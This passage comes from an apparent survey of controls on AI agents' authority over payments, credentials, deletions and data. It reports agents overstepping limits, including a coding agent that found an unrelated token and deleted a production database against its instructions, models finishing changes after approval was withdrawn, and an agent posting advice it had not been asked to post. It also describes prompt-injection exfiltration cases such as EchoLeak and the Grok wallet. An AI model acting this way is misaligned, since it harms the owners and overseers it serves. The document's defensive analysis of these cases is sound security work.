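price = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

where each w is the power of a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 with one of these and 3 with two, and the ceiling forbids all three together. Dropping a permission doesn't lower s, because the agent may remember what it read.

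In the worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. An agent fixing a failed build first borrows permission to read the code, at 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it also borrows write access, and six minutes later it returns both, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. The agent sees these amounts in advance, which should encourage it to ask for less.

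Another agent in the example reads an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. It borrows access to eight private repositories before the price becomes too high. When it tries to publish through a public repository, the ceiling blocks the attempt because the session already includes untrusted text and private data. The agent loses all eight permissions when the budget runs out, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes.

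These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour visible, and the researchers warn against treating them as results. They did no empirical evaluation. Nobody has yet tested whether agents respond sensibly to the prices, which is the new part of the proposal. An agent might ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. The proposal does address a real problem. In a study of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

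The budget also sets a mathematical bound that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, provided the issuer controls every route by which the agent can act. Without top-ups, an agent with a full budget can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour. At a multiplier of 3, that is enough for at most five read permissions held for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues say that this "limits exposure rather than harm", since an agent can disclose a file in seconds.

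### Session keys and prepaid allowances

Payments are easier to limit because money is already a number. A programmable account is a small program on the blockchain that holds the money and controls which signatures are accepted, whereas anyone with the private key to an ordinary blockchain account can spend from it. The owner can register an extra key for the agent, called a session key, and attach rules to it, such as 50 dollars a day, two approved payees and an expiry on Friday. If the agent signs a payment of 60 dollars, the account blocks it even though the signature is genuine.

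Gong recommends putting firm limits like these as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's other software misbehaves. The account can check whether a payee is on a list, but not whether paying that supplier today is a good idea, so that decision stays with the agent or goes to a person.

A prepaid allowance needs fewer rules, since the agent can't spend more than the owner has deposited. Wallets that agents control themselves work this way, as do sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo. The payer locks a sum in escrow, and the agent signs vouchers against it as it uses a service, without a blockchain transaction for each one. In *SoK*, a survey of security in payments by agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged this protocol the most mature of those they examined. But if the software refills the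 deposit whenever it runs low, the deposit no longer limits the loss.

### Signed mandates

A shop that receives an order from an agent also needs to know that a person authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, provides signed mandates as evidence. Google announced the protocol in September 2025. In April, Nawrocki (2026) reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that Google is handing it to the alliance, an industry standards group.

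AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying, from the Payment Mandate, which covers paying for it. Each has an open and a closed form. Suppose a user wants an agent to buy an office chair for no more than 300 dollars by Friday. According to an explanation by the payments vendor Eco, the process works like this:

1. The user signs open mandates that state the conditions, name the agent's public key and expire as soon as the task allows.
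2. The agent finds a chair, and the shop prepares a checkout with the final price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key, without going back to the user.
4. The parties responsible for verification compare the closed mandates with every condition in the open ones.

The agent's key works only for what the user has authorised, and if there is a dispute, the mandates show who agreed to what. But an attacker who steers the agent to a dishonest shop can sell it a worthless chair for 299 dollars, and every signature will be valid. A supporter of the read-and-recommend view would have the user approve the actual chair. That takes one click, but an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases an hour would be pointless if the user had to approve each one.

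### The eight checks in AESP

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) gives a fairly complete set of rules for an agent's spending. Software outside the agent's reach runs eight checks in order before signing a payment. The sample settings come from Wang's plan for testing the system, and the amounts are in a single currency.

| Check | Sample setting |
|---|---|
| 1. Size of the payment | At most 100 |
| 2. Time of day | Between 09:00 and 21:00 |
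| 3. Recipient's address | One of 10 approved addresses |
| 4. Blockchain | One of three |
| 5. Type of operation | One of four |
| 6. First payment | A person reviews the agent's first payment under the policy |
| 7. Remaining balance | At least 10 |
| 8. Total spending | At most 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month |

If a payment passes every check, the software signs it without anyone's approval. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who has 30 minutes to answer by default. Raising a spending limit requires the owner's fingerprint or face. The software reserves each amount as it checks the total.

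When an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If an owner adds a generous policy for emergencies and forgets to remove it, the looser limits therefore apply every day. Wang also acknowledges that an attacker could send so many requests for review that the owner starts approving them without looking.

Wang predicts that the checks will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments, but has published no results yet. That is a low bar, because about 950 of the 1,000 attacks planned for the test are designed to break at least one rule, so software that applied the rules correctly would stop about 95% of the attacks. An attacker who knows the limits will stay within them, for example by spending the whole day's allowance in the first few seconds after 09:00.

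### The most an attacker can take

Even then, the limits put a ceiling on the loss:

greatest loss ≈ spending limit per period × number of periods before revocation

Suppose an agent may spend 500 dollars a day, an attacker takes control of it, and the owner notices and revokes its permission after three days. The loss is about 1,500 dollars, or up to 2,000 if the theft runs from Monday evening to Thursday evening and so uses four daily allowances. If the agent instead holds an unlimited key to an account containing 250,000 dollars, the attacker can take everything in the first minute, so noticing after three hours rather than three days would not reduce the loss.

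Longer-term limits help if nobody notices a problem for a while. A limit of 500 dollars a day allows 7,000 dollars of spending over two weeks, but adding a weekly limit of 2,000 reduces that to about 4,000. The calculation also depends on revocation working. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling their agents, as they would test any other feature. In Wang's system, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, but this doesn't recall payments the agent has already signed.

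This is the strongest argument for the third position, because a company can compare the bound with what the agent is worth. If the agent saves 100 dollars of staff time on each of 250 working days, the 25,000 dollars saved in a year would cover an occasional loss of 1,500.

The comparison looks worse if many people use the same agent. An injection that works on one copy will probably work on others, and if 10,000 customers each lost 1,500 dollars, the total would be 15 million dollars. Mao and colleagues argue similarly that a false signal in a market could set off the same trade by many agents at once, and that limits on each agent wouldn't prevent the combined damage. Supporters of a gate would add that a check against the purchase order might prevent a theft that a spending limit would only cap.

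### Deletions, leaks and grants of access

The formula assumes that the limit measures the harm, that the harm adds up steadily, and that it stops when the owner revokes the permission. These assumptions are roughly true of payments, but not of many other actions.

The possible damage is hard to judge from a limit of ten deletions a day, because the ten could be old drafts or customer databases. If there is no backup, the first deletion may do all the harm. Revoking the agent's token afterwards prevents further deletions but does not restore the lost data.

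An agent with an outside connection can leak a table of customer records to an attacker before anybody notices, and the attacker keeps the copy after the token expires. Limiting the number of records helps only if they are about equally sensitive, and a single record may contain an administrator's password.

An expiring permission can give an attacker lasting access if it lets the agent grant access to others. If an agent's token allows it to invite new users, an attacker who controls the agent for a few seconds can make it add an administrator account. Even if the token expires a minute later, the attacker can keep using the new account until the owner finds it, and may have created others by then.

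Supporters of the third position mostly accept that small, expiring permissions are not enough in these cases. Microsoft recommends separate approval for deletions, exports and changes of privilege. Parkinson and colleagues would either use the ceiling to forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one, and the ceiling in their GitHub example forbids deletion and administrative changes. For such actions, the agent can again only make proposals that somebody else must approve.

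## Does harm pass through whoever holds the key?

A model without keys can still cause damage. Keeping a key away from a model helps prevent theft, but it does not by itself prevent misuse, where whoever holds the key carries out a request they should have refused. Tymshare's compiler did this when it overwrote the billing file.

### Testing whether a vault hides the key

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested protection against credential theft. Their employer, Corvic AI, makes a credential broker called Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code names a connector, such as GitHub's, and the broker adds the stored credential to requests sent to that service's address.

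On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments, each with access to one connector, inside the sandbox where the platform executes agents' code. They prepared 16 probes and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. Some probes searched for the credential in environment variables, in 12 files where programs commonly store secrets, and in the request before it left the sandbox. Others called websites that echo back whatever they receive, to test whether the broker would send the credential to the wrong place.

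A sandbox with no network connection would pass all these tests, so the researchers also had to show that the broker worked. Their code called GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub's reply identified the account, which means the broker had added one on the way.

All 16 probes gave the expected result, and none found the credential. The connector in the other experiment, for a Federal Reserve data service, failed because the broker put the key in a different part of the request from where the service expected it. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately, but it shows that a company can store a key safely and still configure it wrongly.

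This is fairly good evidence that the product hides a key from code in its sandbox. But Corvic's staff ran the tests in the company's own account, with a small set of probes they chose. They didn't test redirects, in which a server sends the caller to another address and a badly written broker might send the credential there too. They also didn't run a standard prompt injection test, which they call the most valuable next step.

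Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats with and without a vault, on a scale that goes up to 25. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They don't claim that a vault prevents misuse.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the event about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account after recovering the data.

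According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It had no token for this, so it looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request using the token, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

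Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts. The token was long-lived, was stored on the user's machine and had the widest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the account. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume, as it would have for any deployment script. Someone who deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the older route the agent used had no such delay.

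The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had run one anyway, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is more generated text, so this answer, which Crane calls a confession, may not describe what caused the deletion. The agent's failure to follow its instructions is better evidence, and it supports Crane's conclusion that rules in a prompt are only advice.

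The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project and environment, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Both may be partly right, because Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained permissions only for the kind meant for outside applications. A token limited to PocketOS's live project might therefore still have been able to delete its data, although the company wanted the token only for web domains.

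Crane and Abdelwahab also give conflicting accounts of the backups. Crane believed they had been deleted too, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy. Over the weekend, renters arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster.

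On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, as Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab says the customer recovered all of it. But the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

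Railway has since changed the older route so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups too. It also plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because a developer could connect an agent to the server and still leave an old token in a file the agent can read.

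PocketOS hadn't given its agent that token for the task, so a list of the credentials configured for the agent's tools would have missed it. Withholding one key doesn't help if the agent can reach another. A broker protects only the secrets moved into it, and Corvic's search of 12 common locations might well have missed a token in an unrelated file. The developer has to find and remove every usable credential from the machine, or run the agent on a machine that never had any.

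Railway's 48-hour delay gives a different kind of protection because it applies no matter who sends the request or which token they use. It works for deletions because Railway can keep the data a little longer, but it wouldn't help with leaks or blockchain payments.

### A wallet emptied without a stolen key

Turnkey's *Why the AI transformation in finance needs governance at the signing layer* reports that in 2026 an attacker took roughly 200,000 dollars from an agent-controlled wallet by sending a crafted message, without stealing a private key. Turnkey sells software that controls signing, and the article names neither the wallet nor a source.

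The details match a loss on 4 May from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. The company Bankr creates a wallet for each X account that uses its service, and its bot carries out payment instructions in posts. After reportedly widening the wallet's permissions, an attacker got Grok to publish a post that the bot treated as an instruction, and the bot sent the attacker three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. Grok only produced text, so in Miller and Shapiro's terms it had the authority to move the money but not the permission.

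The evidence for this case is weak. Neither Bankr nor xAI appears to have published a technical report. The closest thing to a first-hand account is a post by Bankr's team, quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, its reporters couldn't examine the attacker's message because it had been deleted. The public blockchain record shows the tokens moved, but not why. Estimates of their value range from about $150,000 to $200,000, and Bankr's developer says 80% has been returned. It isn't clear who held the key, since Bankr says in its post that it doesn't hold keys, while BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed the transfer.

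The case is also easy to confuse with a later breach at Bankr, described in *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack*. In that breach, the attacker may have obtained the wallets' recovery phrases. If so, it involved stolen keys, unlike the earlier case.

If Bankr's developer is right about the cause of the May loss, a simple rule to ignore posts from Grok would have prevented it. An earlier version of the bot had this rule, but the programmers left it out when they rewrote the software. Bankr has now added a stricter block, and owners can stop the bot from acting on posts at all.

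An agent can also lose money without an attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for the equivalent of $320. The operator estimated the loss at $450,000, and reports described it as an error. A limit on the amount or the recipient would have worked in both cases.

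*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a small test of checks like these. Two Claude models each attempted ten tasks with a test wallet, and six of the tasks contained injected instructions. The models resisted most of the attacks, but both proposed a deposit into the same fraudulent service. The paper's own signer and a plain list of permitted destinations both blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the attack, both variants of a language-model judge allowed the deposit. Twenty runs are too few to estimate how often attacks succeed, and the models knew they were using a test system, which may have made them more careful.

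### Checking where each part of a proposal came from

A list of permitted payees works when someone can write it in advance. But an agent repairing software may need to act on a file name found in a stranger's bug report. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a gate, called CXI, that checks the origin of each field in a request.

It addresses what he calls "authority laundering", in which text that should only be evidence ends up determining what happens. For example, an agent might read a log of failed tests that outsiders can influence. The agent can reasonably use the log to find out which file failed, but the log shouldn't determine which tool the agent runs or establish that somebody has approved a change.

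Under CXI, a policy classifies every field of every request. Untrusted text (W) can't determine a protected field (X), such as the tool, the payee or the approval status. The exception is a value that a trusted program has validated for that particular field (D):

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

A file path from the log can therefore fill the file-path field once the validator has confirmed that it points inside the project, but it can't be used to choose a command. The agent may also quote the log in a comment, but if another agent later reads that comment, the quoted text counts as untrusted again.

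The rule covers influence as well as copying. If text in a malicious log leads a model to choose the deletion tool, the log has influenced the choice even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list. Nobody can reliably trace such influence inside a model that has read everything. The strictest form of CXI therefore has the model produce each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted material and values validated for that field. Operators who run a model on their own computers can check this fairly closely, but customers of a hosted model can only record what they sent to it.

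An action can have correct fields and still be one that shouldn't happen at all, or should happen only once. The gate therefore also requires a single-use permission for the request, and a separate authorisation of what a code change or database command will do. It ties all of these to one fixed record of the action, so any later change invalidates them.

Santos-Grueiro tested the design in several ways. In 192 prepared cases, a check of the request's format alone let an unauthorised action through every time, and CXI never did. He also ran 400 coding tasks, with these results:

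| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| The software couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed change had no authorisation | 61 |
| The change went ahead but didn't complete the task | 35 |
| An unauthorised action took effect | 0 |

The models needed restraining. In attack cases where open-weight models could choose between a permitted and a forbidden action, they chose the forbidden one 196 times out of 300. Explaining the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67.

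The zeros mainly show that the software enforced the policies Santos-Grueiro had written. Writing them took some effort, since they cover 24 kinds of action and 149 fields. An audit produced 18 findings, half of them serious, and the early problems included approvals expressed in ordinary language. He reports that the final set of policies had no problems that blocked its use, but another company would have to write and review its own policies.

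CXI depends on the policy, the validators, the records of where text came from and the gate's software all being trustworthy, and on every request passing through the gate. PocketOS's agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a gate on PocketOS's side would have helped only if it had controlled every route out of the machine. The design suits the Grok case better, because a stranger's post is untrusted text and an address in it couldn't become the payee without a validator's approval. The inflated invoice would still pass if the policy let the bill set the amount.

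### Checking again when the change takes effect

A request can have the right origins and still be out of date. In a second paper, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers an agent that prepares a software release with its owner's approval. The owner then withdraws the approval, but the files stay the same, so they pass a version check and the service publishes the release anyway.

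He found 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw in which an approval failed to cover what the product did. The flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 of the advisories, the product went beyond the approval, for example by running an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, something changed between the approval and the action, such as when somebody rewrote a script after the user had approved it.

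His remedy, commit-time authorisation, moves the last check into the service that makes the change, as part of the same indivisible step. The service must find at least one complete justification with five parts:

- an approval that is still in force and names this exact change
- the facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of a file, which must still be true
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
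- a match between the request and the change that the approval covers
- confirmation that nobody has cancelled this run of the task

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, approves it again after the ticket moves to version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, and the second includes the current version number. A program that checks each part separately will find an approval in force and a current version number, although no approval in force covers version 8. The correct rule is ∃J ∀p (some justification J has every part p valid), but the faulty program checks ∀p ∃J (every part is valid in some justification).

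This is harder when one company's service records approvals and another's makes the change, because neither can lock the other's data. The approval service instead issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact change. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is off by at most ε seconds, the change can happen no later than τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation is issued. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the change might still go through up to 32 seconds after issue, even if the approval has since been withdrawn.

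Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents needed this protection. Five models carried out office and software tasks under instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, circumstances changed so that the agent no longer had authority to make the change. The table shows how often the agent finished the task anyway when the service was unprotected.

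| Model | No signal of the change | Agent received a notice | Agent could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is a little unfair to the models, since it includes some changes that none of their tools could reveal. Among the 14 changes they could have noticed, GPT still went ahead 8 times and Sonnet 9. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice. Giving them a way to check helped much less, except with GPT, which checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs.

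No unauthorised change got through when the service made the final check, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 12 coding runs by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. The service refused all 12 attempts, and in 11 runs the agent published to staging instead, which the instructions allowed and had its own approval. In 12 matching runs without the check, the agents published to the live system every time. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

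Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made unauthorised changes in all three of their runs after a late withdrawal of approval. The official scorer gave all 12 runs full marks because it checked only the final state of the database.

Commit-time authorisation requires trust in the service that makes the change, the monitor that selects the justification, and whoever issues approvals and reports the current facts. The policy must also list every fact that matters. Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proofs cover a mathematical model of the system, not the Python programs he ran.

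A check of this kind at Railway could have saved PocketOS's database even with the token stored in a file. The token was valid, but nobody had approved deleting that volume. Railway would have had to require such approval from every customer, including those whose scripts routinely delete volumes. For the Grok wallet, the outcome would have depended on what Bankr accepted as approval. If a post from Grok's account counted as the owner's consent, the check would have allowed the payment to the attacker, because the payment would have had a current approval for the right amount and recipient.

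## Is a model that only reads and recommends safe?

The safety of a model that only reads and recommends depends heavily on whether the person approving its recommendations understands them. A program can check that a manager's approval is current and covers the right payment, but not that the manager understood the payment. Limiting the model to reading and recommending also doesn't guarantee that what it has read won't leak.

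### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it to them.

An assistant can leak a company's data without having permission to change its records. Suppose it can read invoices, search contracts and open web pages. A fraudster sends an invoice containing instructions to look up a rival supplier's price, then open a web address that includes it. This attack requires all three abilities. If the assistant couldn't search the contracts, it would have no price to leak. If it read only text from trusted staff, the fraudster couldn't plant the instructions. If it couldn't open web pages,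 it might still be fooled, but the price would stay inside the company.

A way for data to leave is the easiest of the three to overlook, because so many features provide one. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and any link that the user might click. A person can also send data out. If the assistant drafts a reply that quotes the rival's price and a busy clerk sends it, the fraudster gets the price even though the assistant has no email tool.

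According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
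- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate on its own, and at a minimum needs supervision, such as a person's approval.

A read-and-recommend model usually processes untrusted input and has access to sensitive systems or private data, so it follows Meta's Rule of Two only if it can't communicate externally. Read-only credentials don't guarantee this. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. The user confirms every booking, and the assistant may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself.

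The rule also lets an agent change properties during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet relies on the same order.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a design can follow it and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. It also lists misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious result of prompt injection. Most of the remaining danger from a model that only gives advice comes from these problems.

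### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read an employee's emails and files to answer questions about them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in the product, describes how an outsider could email an employee and later receive confidential data from Copilot's answer to an unrelated question, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so the data left in the address of an image that loaded automatically.

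The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft said it had no evidence of attacks on customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes certain links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Excluding those messages restores a boundary, but Copilot may then miss relevant information.

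*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers demonstrated that the flaw could be used to steal data, but nobody has identified a victim. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in live use. Willison also lists similar flaws in other products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

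A related flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not see it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

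A list of permitted websites doesn't always stop data from leaving. Copilot had such a list, but one of Microsoft's own services on it would fetch an outside address on request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar mistake in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's servers, so they were on its network filter's list. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for an Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account, and the filter allowed it. A proxy now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting everything anyone can do there.

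### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A second engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse it. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, the agent posted an answer on the forum without asking that engineer for permission.

The answer was wrong, and an engineer who followed it exposed large amounts of company and user data to staff who weren't authorised to see it. NDTV says the exposure lasted about two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest level of severity. Neither article describes the advice, so it is hard to judge how easily the engineer could have spotted the mistake.

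Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because it was labelled as such in a footer and the employee acknowledged this in a reply. Clayton added that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

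Clayton's defence is partly right, because the agent didn't change who could see the data. But posting on a forum is also a state change, and an agent limited to reading and recommending couldn't have done it. Its answer would have gone only to the engineer who asked for the analysis. That engineer might have noticed the error, or might have pasted the answer into the forum.

The engineer who followed the advice had the access needed to expose the data and used it voluntarily, so withholding credentials from the agent made no difference. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved, so closing every outward channel wouldn't have helped either.

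### How well people check an agent's work

The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite matches Anthropic's published figure for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says people paid less attention to each approval prompt as they saw more of them. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They seemed to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step, which works only if trouble is visible in time.

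Finding out how many harmful requests people approve requires an experiment in which the researchers know which requests are harmful.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers each review 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one example, a user asks the agent to send an auditor only the total figures from some invoices. Injected text causes the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and filename both look fine, so the reviewer has to know what went into the file to spot the problem.

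The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
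| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped, although people took longer and reported more mental effort. The benefit of reorganising the log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people using either of the last two screens approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

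These results also show why a company can learn little from an overall approval rate about how well reviewers catch harmful requests. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer with the error rates from the first screen would approve 91.3% of all requests. A reviewer who approved harmless requests at the same rate but refused every harmful one would approve 90.8%.

Real reviewers may do worse than these volunteers, who knew their task was to approve or refuse requests and saw a harmful request half the time. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people who were simply trying to get work done. Each completed three tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. For example, hidden text in a CV changed one agent's ranking of job candidates, and another agent recommended a malicious software package. Many of the tasks required only advice from the agent.

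Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing. Among participants who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants identified the attack. Before the tasks, 75.9% had said they often checked an AI's work.

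This fits automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check it too little. But the study had no group that did the same tasks without an agent, so it doesn't measure how much the agent reduced people's vigilance. The comparison between warnings is also less reliable because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but gives group sizes of 183, 60 and 60 beside the results. The safest conclusion is that most people missed the manipulation under every kind of warning.

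### Persuasion without permissions

A model's advice can be persuasive as well as wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament.

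The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win a £1,000 bonus. In the final experiment, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from presenting more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This supports the idea behind Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle.

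The experiments concerned opinions and donations, so they don't show how easily a model could persuade a clerk to make a fraudulent payment. The clerk can check the invoice against a purchase order, which may make persuasion harder. Still, the donation result shows that a system with no payment credential can cause people to spend money.

### The Bybit theft

The display a person relies on can be false even when no model is involved. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The wallet required several people to sign each transaction, and the thieves got the signatures without stealing the signers' keys.

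The signers used a web page from Safe, the company that made the wallet software. Investigators found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the code behind the page so that it treated Bybit's wallet differently. The page showed the signers a routine transfer to one of Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction sent to their signing devices replaced the program controlling the wallet and gave the attackers control of the money. The devices displayed too little readable detail to make the difference obvious.

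Several people checked the transaction, but they all relied on the same false page. If a language model writes the description a person reads before signing, an attacker who controls the model can deceive that person in the same way. The transaction-crafter design avoids this only if the wallet's own pop-up explains the transaction clearly.

### Displays that the agent doesn't write

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing protection "consent integrity". It has four conditions:

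1. A trusted program creates the display from the actual action and doesn't rely on the agent's description.
2. The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or what the action will delete.
3. The agent can't alter the display or answer on the person's behalf.
4. The approval works only for that exact action.

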